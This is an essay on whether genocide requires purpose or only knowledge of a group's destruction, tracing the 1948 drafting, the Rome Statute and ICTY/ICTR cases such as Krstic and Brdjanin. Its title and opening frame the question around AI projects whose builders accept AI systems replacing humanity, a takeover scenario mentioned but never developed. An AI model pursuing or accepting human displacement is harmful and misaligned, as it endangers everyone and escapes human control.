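# Genocidal intent and AI projects that accept human disappearance without seeking it

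## What the crime of genocide requires of the mind

Under international law, genocide differs from other mass killing because the person who commits it must intend to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. The United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted this definition on 9 December 1948 in the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide, and international tribunals have used the same wording in genocide trials since the 1990s. The drafters had in mind the Holocaust, in which the killers wanted their victims gone. The harder question is whether people commit genocide when they want something else, such as land or electricity, and know that getting it will cause a group to disappear, even though they do not want that.

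International tribunals have mostly held that genocidal intent means purpose, so accepting a group's destruction without seeking it is not enough. Some scholars think the tribunals are wrong. The dispute matters for a replacement project, meaning work on AI whose builders expect, accept or want AI systems to take humanity's place. Such a project would also raise legal questions about victims and acts, but we assume here, for the sake of argument, that every element of the crime other than the mental one is present.

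### Two layers of intent

Article II of the Convention lists five underlying acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, inflicting living conditions "calculated to bring about its physical destruction", imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly moving the group's children to another group. Any one of these becomes genocide when a person commits it "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a protected group "as such". The Convention protects only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups.

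The German criminal lawyer Ambos (2009), in *What does 'intent to destroy' in genocide mean?*, separates two mental elements in the definition of genocide. The first applies to the underlying act, so someone who kills must intend to kill and know that the victims belong to a protected group. The second is the special intent, or dolus specialis, to destroy a protected group, in whole or in part, as such. This intent turns an underlying act into genocide. Ambos gives the example of a white racist who intends to destroy the black population of a large city but, acting alone, manages to kill only a few people. Those killings are enough for genocide because the perpetrator has to intend the wider destruction but does not have to achieve it.

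A people can also vanish without anyone having committed genocide, at least on the usual reading. In *Study of the Question of the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, a report by a UN special rapporteur, Ruhashyankiko (1973) quotes a commentator who put measures that destroy a group "without the intention of such purpose and result" outside the Convention. Such measures may still be unlawful, since murder and crimes against humanity are separate charges. Schabas, in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention*, cites a 1948 UN Secretariat study that treated genocide, narrowly defined, as already a case of extermination, a crime against humanity. So a person who knowingly wipes out a people without the special intent may still face a charge of extermination.

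### Four builders of one dam

Suppose that an ethnic group of 4,000 people lives only in one valley. Here are four people who might build a dam there.

- (a) The exterminator builds the dam to kill the villagers. Their destruction is his purpose, and he wants it as an end.
- (b) The clearer wants electricity. The villagers live on the site and will not leave, so he has them killed and then builds. He also acts with purpose, since their deaths are his means of getting the site.
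- (c) The regretful builder wants electricity and is certain that the rising water will drown the villagers, who have no way out. Their deaths do nothing for him. This is oblique intent: acting in the certainty or near certainty that a result will follow, without wanting it.
- (d) The gambler has a report from his engineers that puts the chance of the villagers drowning at 25%. He accepts the risk and builds. This is recklessness, which civil-law systems treat roughly as dolus eventualis, though they draw the line in different places.

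One way to tell the clearer from the regretful builder is to imagine that the villagers survive by accident. The clearer has failed, because people still occupy his site, but the regretful builder has lost nothing and is probably relieved.

The purpose-based reading of special intent covers anyone who seeks the group's destruction as an end or as a means, which includes the exterminator and the clearer. The knowledge-based reading could also cover the regretful builder, because it treats knowing that the group will perish as enough in certain conditions. Neither reading covers the gambler. He thinks the villagers will probably live, and a person cannot know something he believes is unlikely.

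The regretful builder is the case where the two layers of intent matter. He kills 4,000 people, and many legal systems would treat his certainty that they would die as intent to kill. Whether the same certainty amounts to intent to destroy the group they made up is a separate question.

The word "intent" does not settle that question, because lawyers have long used it to mean both knowledge and purpose. Greenawalt (1999), in *Rethinking Genocidal Intent*, argues for the knowledge-based reading and collects examples of each use. In an 1868 English case, Barrett blew up a wall to free two prisoners, knowing that people lived nearby. He did not want to hurt anyone, but the court convicted him because he foresaw death or serious injury. Traditional common law generally held that people intended whatever they knew to be practically certain. But it also had "specific intent" crimes such as larceny,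 which a thief commits only if he aims to deprive the owner permanently. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, dissenting in the US Supreme Court in 1919, conceded that in ordinary legal talk intent meant no more than knowledge, but he thought that, in exact speech, a person intends a consequence only if it is "the aim of the deed".

Later codes addressed this in different ways. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft of 1962, avoids the word "intent" and distinguishes purpose (the result is the actor's "conscious object"), knowledge (he is aware that it is "practically certain") and recklessness (he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk). Minnesota and Wisconsin kept phrases such as "with intent to" but defined them to cover a person who is sure of a result as well as one who seeks it. Under either state's code, the regretful builder would have had "intent". The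 criminal code of Yugoslavia before 1991 was broader still. It covered people who acted knowing that a forbidden consequence could follow, which would include the gambler.

Defenders of the purpose-based reading can reply that genocide, like larceny, has an aim beyond the physical act. Ambos accepts that structure but denies that it determines how strong the intent must be. He seems right, because the definition of a crime can include a further result without specifying whether the person must want that result or only be sure of it.

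### Motive, and the words "as such"

Motive is the reason behind an intention. Greenawalt borrows a textbook example of a man who breaks into a house to take money because he has debts to pay. His intent is to take the money, and his motive is to pay the debts. Criminal courts usually need only the intent. Greenawalt adds that the boundary depends on how legislators define the crime, since a state of mind that counts as motive for one offence is specific intent for another if the definition includes it.

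The clearer's motive, electricity, is innocent by itself, but it does not excuse his criminal intent. The Appeals Chamber of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal that tried individuals for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, held in 2001 that a personal motive such as economic benefit or political advantage does not exclude special intent, as Ambos reports.

The phrase "as such" at the end of the definition complicates the question of intent. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explained in 1996 that the perpetrator must intend to destroy the group as a separate and distinct entity, and that intending to kill some individuals because they belong to it is not enough. In July 2004, the appeals judges of the ICTR, the UN tribunal for crimes in Rwanda, considered the phrase in the case of Eliézer Niyitegeka, a government minister during the 1994 genocide. They held that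 "as such" distinguishes mass murder from crimes that target a group because of its nationality, race, ethnicity or religion. The perpetrator must attack the victims because they belong to the group, but having other motives as well does not prevent a conviction.

Under that ruling, the clearer cannot defend himself by saying he wanted the electricity, but a prosecutor would still have to show that he had the villagers killed because of the group they belonged to. He will answer that he would have killed anybody who lived on the site. His answer is weak if he treated the people itself as the obstacle, or chose this valley because nobody would defend this particular people. It is stronger if he never thought about who they were. The regretful builder has an easier defence, since he did not pick victims at all and the villagers live where the water will go.

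### What the drafters said about foreseen destruction

The Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944 for a coordinated plan of actions "with the aim of annihilating the groups themselves". That wording suggests purpose, but Greenawalt points out that Lemkin applied the word to a very wide range of occupation policies, including cheap alcohol in wartime Poland, and it is hard to fit all of them into a plan to destroy anyone. The General Assembly named no mental element when it first declared genocide a crime in December 1946.

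The UN Secretariat wrote the first full draft of the Convention in June 1947, with Lemkin as one of its three expert advisers. The draft defined genocide as a criminal act against a group "with the purpose of destroying it", wholly or partly, or of preventing its survival or development. In its commentary, the Secretariat described genocide as the deliberate destruction of a human group and insisted on this strict definition because the idea could otherwise expand "indefinitely". Of all the texts from those two years, this draft gives the clearest support for the purpose-based reading. Under its wording, the regretful builder, who accepts human disappearance without seeking it, would not be committing genocide. However, later drafters replaced "purpose" with "intent" in the Convention.

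The Secretariat also wanted to punish preparation. Ruhashyankiko records a proposal, close to a clause in the 1947 draft, that would have covered "studies and research for the purpose of developing the technique of genocide", along with supplying materials "with the knowledge that they are intended for genocide". The drafters could therefore write "knowledge" when they meant it. But the supplier had to know that somebody else intended genocide, which differs from foreseeing a group's end as a side effect of one's own work. States rejected the clause twice, and its opponents argued that the rules on conspiracy, attempt and complicity would cover the most serious cases.

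A committee of seven states prepared the next draft in April and May 1948. Its American chairman, John Maktos, suggested defining genocide as the intentional destruction of groups "as such". The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, objected that the destruction had to be because of the victims' race, nationality or beliefs. The French delegate agreed, arguing that counting destruction for any reason as genocide would contradict the committee's earlier decision that intention was paramount. Maktos worried that if the text named reasons, perpetrators would claim other ones, and that a government might, for instance, eliminate a political group on economic grounds. The committee overruled him and wrote that the destruction must be "on grounds of" the victims' origin, belief or opinion.

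In the autumn of 1948 the draft went to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, where some delegates attacked the requirement of intent. According to Ruhashyankiko, one amendment would have replaced "committed with the intent to destroy" with "aimed at the physical destruction of" groups. Its sponsors wanted a looser requirement, though in English "aimed at" sounds at least as strict as "intent". They feared that perpetrators would plead an absence of intent, and they explained that genocide should cover acts "resulting in" the destruction of a group. Opponents answered that without intent nobody could distinguish genocide from ordinary murder, and the committee did not accept the change. Ruhashyankiko agreed with the opponents and added that the line between genocide and war crimes would also disappear.

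This refusal does not show that the committee wanted to acquit a person who knew for certain what he was about to do. A test of results alone would convict the regretful builder, the gambler who lost, and even a careless builder who never thought about the valley, and the committee plainly did not want that. But counting certainty as a kind of intent is a much smaller step than abolishing the requirement of intent.

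Foreseen destruction came up again when Venezuela proposed to delete the list of grounds and restore the words "as such". New Zealand's delegate, Mr. Reid, objected that modern war was total, that bombing might destroy whole groups, and that without a list of motives such bombing "might be called a crime of genocide". Greenawalt infers that Reid took "intent" alone to cover more than purpose. The inference is reasonable, but Reid's example is ambiguous. He did not say whether he meant an air force that destroys a people in order to win a war, like the clearer, or one that destroys a people while bombing something else, like the regretful builder.

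The Venezuelan wording passed by 27 votes to 22, with two abstentions, but its supporters disagreed about what it meant. France and Haiti supported it because the Venezuelan delegate had explained that a group "must be destroyed qua group", so motive was implied. Brazil supported it because it left motives out. The chairman reminded the delegates that they were voting on the text, not on anyone's interpretation of it. On 19 October, the day after the vote, Uruguay's delegate listed three incompatible readings, one of which was that the wording required a "special intent to destroy a group", whatever the motive. He asked for a working group to resolve the disagreement, but the committee refused.

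Greenawalt concludes that this history does not clearly support either knowledge or purpose. He takes a side in the dispute, but this claim is modest and the record supports it. Some evidence favours purpose. Ruhashyankiko reports that speakers in the Sixth Committee said no act could count as genocide without dolus specialis, however atrocious it was. But nobody asked whether certain foresight could amount to dolus specialis, and according to Greenawalt, none of the debates included a sustained discussion of what "intent" means.

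### Article 30 of the Rome Statute

Fifty years later, states included a general definition of intent in the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 6 repeats the Convention's definition of genocide. Under Article 30, "unless otherwise provided", a person is liable only if the material elements of a crime "are committed with intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

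That last clause is the knowledge limb, and it describes the regretful builder almost exactly. When water fills a closed valley, the people in it drown in the ordinary course of events, so he could not defend himself by saying he had hoped they would somehow survive.

ICC judges disagreed at first about how much certainty the clause requires. In January 2007, a pre-trial chamber in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga accepted dolus eventualis as a form of intent under Article 30. In June 2009, another chamber rejected this in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo. It reasoned that "will occur" does not mean "may occur", and required virtual certainty. In 2014, the trial judges in Germain Katanga's case and the Appeals Chamber in Lubanga's case adopted the same standard. The gambler's 25% falls far short of it, and a builder who thought the drownings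 merely likely would probably fall short too.

The regretful builder therefore intends the killings in the sense of Article 30. One argument that he also has "intent to destroy" the group is that the Statute defines intent and has no separate definition for genocide. Greenawalt sees the force of this argument, but also the obvious reply that the history of the crime might itself "otherwise provide". He wrote before the Court had judges, and he left the point open.

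A second reply follows from the structure that Ambos describes. Article 30 covers material elements, the things that have to happen for the crime to exist. The group does not have to be destroyed, as the example of the lone racist shows, so the intent to destroy it may fall outside the article. The drafters also limited the article's definitions to "the purposes of this article". Both points favour the purpose-based reading, but not decisively, because a judge could still borrow the article's definition of intent if there were no better one.

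ICC judges have leaned the same way. In *Ethnic Cleansing and Genocidal Intent*, Travis describes a split standard at the Court, which requires specific intent to destroy the group but only knowledge for certain other elements. In its 2009 decision on an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, a pre-trial chamber noted the knowledge-based approach but, according to Ambos, followed the traditional one for top leaders.

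States also adopted the Elements of Crimes to help the Court interpret the Statute. Under this text, judges may infer intent and knowledge from facts and circumstances, so a prosecutor does not need a confession. For genocide, the conduct must also either be part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct against the group or be conduct "that could itself effect such destruction". A dam across a people's only valley would meet the second alternative without any wider campaign, so the regretful builder's defence would depend on his state of mind.

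### Convicting a person and holding a state responsible

The rules described so far apply to individuals. Article IV of the Convention requires states to punish anyone who commits genocide, whether they are rulers, public officials or private individuals with no link to a government. A criminal court considers each accused separately and can convict him as a perpetrator of genocide only if it finds that he personally had the special intent.

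The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states and does not try individuals. In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia and Montenegro, it held that a state can breach the Genocide Convention by committing genocide. This responsibility is not criminal, and the ICJ can find it even when no court has convicted anyone. The ICJ must still establish special intent. Since a state has no mind, the judges look for that intent in the people and organs whose acts count as the state's, or they infer it from a pattern of conduct.

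States also have a duty to prevent genocide. A state can breach it without wanting any group destroyed, if it knew or should have known of a serious danger of genocide and did not use the means it had. But it breaches the duty only if genocide then takes place, so somebody else must have acted with the special intent. A United Nations (2008) introduction to the Convention quotes the ICJ's description of the duty as "normative and compelling", with a scope of its own. Travis recounts that the Court found Yugoslavia had breached it over Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys in 1995.

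## Jelisić, Krstić and Brđanin: when criminal courts require purpose and when knowledge is enough

No international court had tried anyone for genocide before the 1990s, so the judges of the ICTR and the ICTY had little to guide them on what "intent to destroy" meant. They ruled that a person commits genocide only if he seeks the group's destruction. Someone who helps him can be convicted if he knows of that aim, and someone who joins him in a different crime may be convicted if he only foresees the risk of genocide.

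### Two passages in Akayesu

The ICTR delivered the first judgment, *The Prosecutor versus Jean-Paul Akayesu*, on 2 September 1998. Akayesu had been mayor of Taba, a Rwandan commune where at least 2,000 Tutsi died in the massacres of 1994. The trial judges borrowed the idea of special intent from civil-law systems and wrote that it requires a perpetrator who "clearly seeks to produce the act charged", which is the purpose-based reading. In a later passage they again required a clear intent to destroy the group, but added that the offender is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy it.

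Taken literally, the later passage requires much less than the knowledge-based reading does. A person "should have known" something if a careful person would have noticed it, even if he never thought of it himself. A builder who forgot to check whether anyone lived in the valley could then be guilty of genocide. The judges are very unlikely to have meant this, since they required clear intent in the sentence just before. They were probably explaining, loosely, why someone with that intent deserves blame.

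Akayesu's conviction did not depend on whether genocide requires purpose or only knowledge. The judges inferred from his speeches and other evidence that he wanted the Tutsi destroyed. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Paul Akayesu* records that at sentencing they stressed his conscious choice to take part. The "should have known" passage is therefore weak support for the knowledge-based reading. The "clearly seeks" passage is not a ruling against that reading either, because the case did not involve anyone who foresaw the destruction of the Tutsi without wanting it.

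### Goran Jelisić and the word "seeks"

In May 1992 Jelisić, a Bosnian Serb in his early twenties, killed Muslim prisoners in the town of Brčko and at the nearby Luka camp. He called himself the "Serbian Adolf". Witnesses testified that he said he hated Muslims, wanted to kill them all, wanted to sterilise Muslim women, and had to execute twenty or thirty people before he could drink his morning coffee. He confessed to 12 murders, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Jelisic Appeal Judgement*. He pleaded guilty to 31 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity, but not guilty to genocide.

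Although Jelisić had plainly declared his purpose, the trial judges acquitted him of genocide in October 1999, as soon as the prosecution had finished presenting its evidence. They found that the prosecutors had not proved there was a wider plan to destroy the Muslims of Brčko. They also thought that Jelisić, although he obviously singled out Muslims, killed "arbitrarily rather than with the clear intention to destroy a group". He had let some prisoners go, one of them after a game of Russian roulette. The judges attributed the murders to a disturbed personality.

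The prosecutors appealed on both the law and the facts. According to the ICTY appeals judges, they argued that the trial judges were wrong to require special intent if that excluded "the broader notion of general intent". At trial they had argued that the accused needed only to know that his acts would inevitably, or even probably, destroy the group. That standard would have covered the regretful builder, and also a builder who thought the drownings were only likely.

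In July 2001 the appeals judges defined a perpetrator of genocide as someone who, through one of the underlying acts, "seeks to achieve the destruction" of all or part of a protected group. They added that prosecutors need not prove a plan or policy, though a plan can be useful evidence. They agreed with the prosecution that a reasonable court could have found that Jelisić had special intent, since a disturbed man can want to destroy a group and a few random acts of mercy do not show otherwise. But the ICTY's press release *Jelisić Case* (2001) announced that a majority considered it "not appropriate" to send the case back. His acquittal of genocide stood, along with his 40-year sentence for the other crimes.

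This definition became the standard authority for the purpose-based reading. Its authority is limited because the factual dispute was whether Jelisić really wanted to destroy the Muslims of Brčko or only enjoyed killing some of them. No one suggested that he regretted their destruction but went ahead anyway. Still, the prosecutors had argued openly for a broader standard, so the judges chose the word "seeks" deliberately.

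### What Radislav Krstić knew

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, killed between 7,000 and 8,000 Muslim men and boys, and bused the women, children and elderly people out. Some officers of the army's Main Staff, under General Ratko Mladić, directed the killings. They did not have enough men and equipment, so they used men and equipment from the Drina Corps, which was responsible for the area and which Krstić commanded from 13 July. In 2001 trial judges found that he had joined a group carrying out a shared plan to commit genocide, known in law as a joint criminal enterprise, and sentenced him to 46 years in prison.

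In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic* (2004), the appeals judges confirmed that the killings at Srebrenica were genocide. The dead men made up about a fifth of a community of some 40,000. Because the men were officially only missing, many of their widows could not remarry and have more children. The trial judges had found that the community would inevitably disappear and that the Bosnian Serb forces knew this. The appeals judges treated that knowledge as evidence of special intent, together with the scale of the killing and the removal of everyone else, which left nobody to rebuild the community.

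Krstić's lawyers argued that the army killed the men only because they were a military threat. The judges rejected this because the victims included civilians, boys, elderly men and people with severe disabilities. Knowing that a group will disappear can help to prove that someone wanted it to, but the judges also had other evidence. The killers had chosen these men and shot them, so the deaths were not a side effect.

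The judges then asked whether Krstić shared the aim of the officers who planned the killings. The case against him was circumstantial, and a court may infer a state of mind only if no other reasonable inference fits the evidence, a standard that the ICJ later adapted for states. They went through the evidence piece by piece:

- Krstić attended two meetings at the Hotel Fontana, and at one of them Mladić told Muslim representatives that they could "either survive or disappear". But UN officers were in the room, so Mladić was unlikely to be announcing a genocide, or Krstić to have understood him that way.
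- He must have known that soldiers were separating the men from their families. But they might have been screening them for war criminals, as Mladić claimed, or holding them for a prisoner exchange. The prosecution's own expert called the decision to kill them "unfathomable in military terms", so Krstić could not have been expected to guess it.
- On 15 July a colonel named Beara telephoned him and asked for men to help with "3,500 parcels", which the trial judges took to be code for prisoners. Krstić said he would see what he could do. At most, the appeals judges thought, this call showed that he now knew others were committing genocide.
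- His corps supplied 500 litres of fuel to another colonel who was involved in the executions. This too showed only knowledge.

Some of the evidence suggested that Krstić did not have genocidal intent. He had ordered that no harm should come to the civilians on the buses, and he had told a witness that the army ought to let a column of fleeing Muslims pass. Even the trial judges doubted that he would have been involved in such a plan if left to himself. The appeals judges concluded that his whole aim was to drive the Muslims out, whereas some Main Staff officers wanted this as a step towards destroying the community.

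The judges held that knowledge "without more" could not support a finding of genocidal intent. This is partly a point about evidence, but it also assumes a legal rule that knowing about the destruction is not itself a form of special intent. Otherwise, the judges could have found intent once they had established what Krstić knew on 15 July.

The ruling is less clear about the regretful builder than it seems. Krstić knew what other people were doing to the Muslims of Srebrenica, whereas the regretful builder knows what his own dam will do to the villagers. One could hold that knowing about somebody else's crime does not make it yours, and still think that a person who knowingly destroys a people himself intends to destroy it. The judges did not discuss this possibility, but they repeated that genocide has a "stringent requirement of specific intent", which suggests they would have been reluctant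 to accept it.

### The helper who knows

The ICTY appeals judges convicted Krstić of aiding and abetting genocide because by 15 July he knew that some of the Main Staff intended genocide and that they could not carry out the executions without his corps, and he let them use it. The judges held that a person who helps someone else commit a crime of special intent has to know about that intent but does not have to share it. They noted that French, German, Swiss and English law take the same approach.

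The appeals judges cut Krstić's sentence from 46 to 35 years. Aiding and abetting usually carries a shorter sentence than committing the crime, and the judges said that his lack of genocidal intent "significantly diminishes his responsibility". They also took into account that he had played a limited part in providing the men and equipment, had only just taken command, had spent at most two hours at Potočari, where the refugees had gathered, and had issued a written order for humane treatment. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen dissented and would have upheld the original conviction.

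The rule rests on the idea that a helper can be guilty without caring about the outcome. The ICTR judges in Akayesu had quoted an English judge, Patrick Devlin, who said that a man who sells a gun to a murderer is an abettor even if he wants only the profit and is indifferent to whether the victim lives. The ICTR judges thought even a helper who regretted the crime could be an accomplice.

The two tribunals disagreed about which charge fits a helper who knows of the killer's aim. Their statutes punish "complicity in genocide", a phrase from the Convention, and also have a general clause on aiding and abetting. In Akayesu's case, the judges thought that knowledge was enough for complicity but that aiding and abetting required special intent. In Krstić's case, the judges accepted knowledge for aiding and abetting, and said there was authority for requiring special intent for complicity that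 goes beyond aiding and abetting. They pointed to the debates of 1948, when the British delegate proposed adding "deliberate" before "complicity" and withdrew the proposal after others replied that nobody had ever doubted that complicity must be deliberate. The disagreement matters less than it appears to, because prosecutors have a way to convict such a helper on either view.

The case of Vidoje Blagojević shows how much an accomplice has to know. He commanded the Bratunac Brigade, which belonged to Krstić's corps. In January 2005 an ICTY trial chamber convicted him of complicity in genocide, even though it found that he had not known about the mass executions while they were happening. The chamber thought it was enough that he knew about the expulsions, the terrible conditions in which soldiers held the men, and some murders in the town of Bratunac. In May 2007 the appeals judges reversed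 that conviction and reduced his sentence from 18 years to 15. They reasoned that someone who did not know about the mass killings could not have worked out from the rest that other officers meant to destroy the group.

Blagojević knew he was helping to do something criminal and cruel, but that was not enough for this offence. A helper has to know that the perpetrators have the special intent, not merely suspect that things will end badly for the victims.

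### Brđanin and the genocide that someone else commits

A third rule, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, makes people liable for crimes they merely foresaw. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon (2011), an international court that tried political killings in that country, explained it with the example of a bank robbery. A gang agrees to rob a bank with fake weapons so that nobody dies. One robber secretly brings a real gun, another notices and carries on, and the man with the gun shoots and kills a cashier. The robber who noticed is guilty of murder as well as robbery, because he could foresee the killing and willingly took the risk. The robbers who didn't know about the gun are guilty only of robbery.

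The ICTY had adopted this rule in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, and also applied it to Krstić. Krstić had joined a plan to expel the Muslims, and he knew that it would crowd tens of thousands of them into Potočari without adequate shelter, among hostile soldiers. The appeals judges held him responsible for the murders and beatings that other men committed there, although he had ordered that no one be harmed. It was enough that he could foresee these crimes, even if he did not know they were taking place.

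Prosecutors wanted to use the same rule for genocide in the case of Radoslav Brđanin, a leading Bosnian Serb politician in north-western Bosnia in 1992. They argued that he had joined a plan to remove non-Serbs by force and could foresee that others in the group would commit genocide. In November 2003 the trial judges dismissed this part of the case. They said that awareness of a risk of genocide falls short of special intent, so it could not support a conviction.

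On 19 March 2004, the ICTY's appeals judges reversed that ruling in *Prosecutor v Radoslav Brdjanin*. They said the trial judges had confused the elements of a crime with the ways a person can be responsible for it. Special intent is an element of genocide, so whoever commits the underlying act must have it. Extended joint criminal enterprise is a way of holding another person responsible for what the perpetrator did, and it has its own mental requirement, as aiding and abetting does. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused had agreed to a different crime, such as forcible transfer, that he could reasonably foresee that a member of the enterprise would commit an underlying act with genocidal intent, and that this then happened. They would not have to show that he wanted this to happen or was certain it would.

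This requires less than knowledge. On either reading of special intent, the gambler does not commit genocide when he builds his dam. But if he agrees with partners to drive the villagers out by force, aware that one partner hates their people and may kill the villagers to wipe that people out, and the partner does so, the gambler can be guilty of genocide under the Brđanin decision. He takes the same kind of risk in both cases, but in the second his partner has the special intent.

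Judge Shahabuddeen agreed with the result but was uneasy about convicting anyone of genocide without intent. In a separate opinion, he argued that prosecutors must still prove special intent, and that the extended form only gives them another way to do so. He reasoned that if a man can predict that his colleagues may commit genocide and willingly takes that risk, his intent to commit the first crime includes an intent to commit genocide "if and when genocide should be committed".

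Shahabuddeen's argument keeps the principle that everyone guilty of genocide has genocidal intent, but it does so by broadening the meaning of "intent". He confined the argument to joint enterprises and conceded that foresight does not prove intent in all circumstances. But if willingly accepting a possible genocide can amount to special intent, it is not obvious why it should do so only when other people carry out the genocide. The majority gave a simpler explanation, which is that the accused can be held responsible for genocide even if he lacks the intent himself.

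The decision had little practical effect on Brđanin, whom the trial judges acquitted of genocide in September 2004. The IWPR news article *Genocide Without Intent* reported that the judges trying Slobodan Milošević, the former president of Serbia, soon relied on the decision when they let the genocide charges against him go forward. He died in 2006 before they reached a verdict. According to the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, by February 2011 the ICTY's appeal judges had upheld or entered only four convictions under the extended form after a full trial. None was for genocide.

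### Objections to the extended form

Critics of the extended form generally object that it treats a man who foresaw a murder like the man who committed it. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon did not find this objection decisive. It reasoned that the man who foresaw the murder was already a willing party to a crime, helped make the murder possible, and neither stopped it nor left. Judges can give him a lighter sentence to reflect his lesser guilt, and the public needs protection from people who band together to commit crimes.

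But the same judges refused to extend this reasoning to crimes of special intent. They were dealing with terrorism, which under Lebanese law requires an intent to cause a state of terror. Under the extended form, a person could be guilty of committing such a crime without the intent that defines it, which they called "a serious legal anomaly". They acknowledged that the ICTY allowed such convictions for genocide, but thought this was the wrong approach. In their view, someone who foresees a terrorist act and stays in the group should at most be guilty as an accomplice. Antonio Cassese, who presided, had sat with Shahabuddeen on the bench that adopted the extended form in Tadić's case, but the two later disagreed about how far it reached.

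The Lebanon tribunal's ruling does not bind other courts, and the tribunal had no power to try genocide, but its argument is better than the ICTY's. The ICTY's comparison with aiding and abetting overlooks that calling someone an aider makes his lesser role clear, while the extended form of joint criminal enterprise makes him a perpetrator. The appeals judges who decided Krstić's case a month after Brđanin's thought that a man who knew about a genocide but did not share its aim deserved a lesser conviction. It is difficult to see why someone who only foresaw a genocide should receive a graver one.

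Other judges have doubted that the extended form was ever part of general international law. In May 2010, the pre-trial judges of the Cambodian court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders found that the authorities cited in the Tadić case did not establish it for the 1970s, when the crimes took place. The Lebanon tribunal answered only that its cases were more recent and that it could consider later developments.

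The International Criminal Court has not adopted the extended form. None of the forms of responsibility in Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a crime that a person merely foresaw as possible. The closest is a clause on people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime". The Lebanon tribunal had an almost identical clause in its statute and thought that "knowledge" could include foresight and willing risk-taking. That reading would be hard to defend at the ICC, whose judges require virtual certainty under Article 30.

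Helpers who do know can be liable under the common-purpose clause. The ICC convicted Germain Katanga under it in 2014 for contributing to a militia's attack on the Congolese village of Bogoro. He was not convicted of genocide, but a general who lent his troops to a group that he knew to be committing genocide could be liable in the same way. The Statute's separate clause on aiding and abetting is narrower. It covers only people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so Devlin's gun seller could argue that it excludes him because his purpose was money.

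### Why somebody must have the purpose

All of these routes to liability require someone other than the accused to have had special intent. Krstić was guilty of aiding genocide because some of Mladić's officers wanted to destroy the Muslims of Srebrenica. Brđanin could have been guilty only if someone in the group had committed an underlying act with that intent. A commander who had reason to know of his subordinates' crimes and did nothing can also be liable for genocide, but only if they committed it. The court must find that someone had the intent but does not have to identify that person, and in Krstić's case the judges never said which officers had it.

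Suppose that the exterminator, who wants the villagers dead, hires the regretful builder to put up the dam. The builder takes the job for the fee, knowing why his client wants the dam. Under the ICTY's rule he is an accomplice to genocide, and so is an engineer who knowingly works for a client with that aim. Now suppose that the client only wants electricity. The builder does the same work, and both men are still certain that the villagers will die. On the purpose-based reading, neither has committed genocide, so neither can be the other's accomplice to it.

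It is odd that a contractor who pours concrete for a client he knows intends genocide takes part in the crime, while an owner who decides on his own to flood the valley, knowing that a whole people will die, does not. Defenders of the purpose-based reading can say that "genocide" describes what an undertaking is for, and that the owner still faces charges of murder and extermination. That answers the worry that he will escape punishment, but it does not explain why his certainty should count for less than the contractor's. Some scholars have concluded that the courts should treat such certainty as special intent.

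## The proposal that knowledge should be enough

Greenawalt argued in 1999 that knowledge should be enough, two years before the ICTY's appeals judges settled on the word "seeks" in Jelisić's case. Under his proposal, anyone who takes part in a campaign of killing against a group, knowing that it will destroy the group, is guilty of genocide even without wanting that result. Other scholars have since proposed their own versions. Most had in mind soldiers and officials who carry out other people's plans, so their proposals do not cover a leader who foresees the end of a people but directs no campaign against it.

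### Greenawalt's argument

Greenawalt starts from the ambiguity of the word "intent". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows an interpreter to consult the preparatory work when a term is ambiguous, so he turns to the 1948 debates, where he finds more confusion. Belgium's delegate complained that the draft mixed up "acts and consequences" with intention, which suggests that the delegate thought "intent" alone covered more than purpose. Siam's delegate said after the vote that "as such" could mean either "in that" the victims formed a racial or religious group or "because" they did, and that he preferred "in that". Maktos, the American chairman of the drafting committee, compared genocide to a robbery in which the lookout is responsible for a murder that another robber commits.

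If the answer isn't clear from the text or the record, a court can choose the reading that best serves the Convention's purpose. The preamble refers to the "great losses on humanity" that genocide has inflicted. Lemkin worried about losing what each nation would have contributed to the world, and both kinds of loss are the same whatever the killers wanted.

Greenawalt's main objection to the purpose-based reading concerns subordinates. A soldier cannot usually excuse a crime by saying that he followed orders. But if he is charged with genocide, he can say that he killed because an officer told him to and that he did not care whether the group survived. If the court believes him, he had no special intent, and the genocide charge fails even without an excuse. Lebanon's delegate noticed this in 1948 and persuaded the drafting committee to drop its clause on superior orders.

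Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps, was tried in Jerusalem in 1961. The court inferred his intent from the breadth of his work, apparently because nobody could do so much without aiming at the result. Greenawalt imagines that Eichmann had instead run a single death camp and killed whoever arrived. He would have known that he was destroying a people, but his job would not have required any particular attitude towards them. On the purpose-based reading, prosecutors would have to show that he personally wanted to destroy the Jews as a people, and Greenawalt doubts that his private reasons for obeying should matter.

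He also thinks the requirement tempts courts to find purpose where prosecutors have proved only participation. The judges in Akayesu's case admitted that genocidal intent is "difficult, even impossible, to determine" and allowed courts to infer it from what other people had done to the same group. Greenawalt objects that if taking part in a campaign is enough to show purpose, the requirement adds nothing when courts judge individual defendants. Courts may also feel pressure to portray every defendant as a fanatic. Israel's Supreme Court wrote of Eichmann's "insatiable bloodthirstiness", while the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, thought he had nothing personal against Jews.

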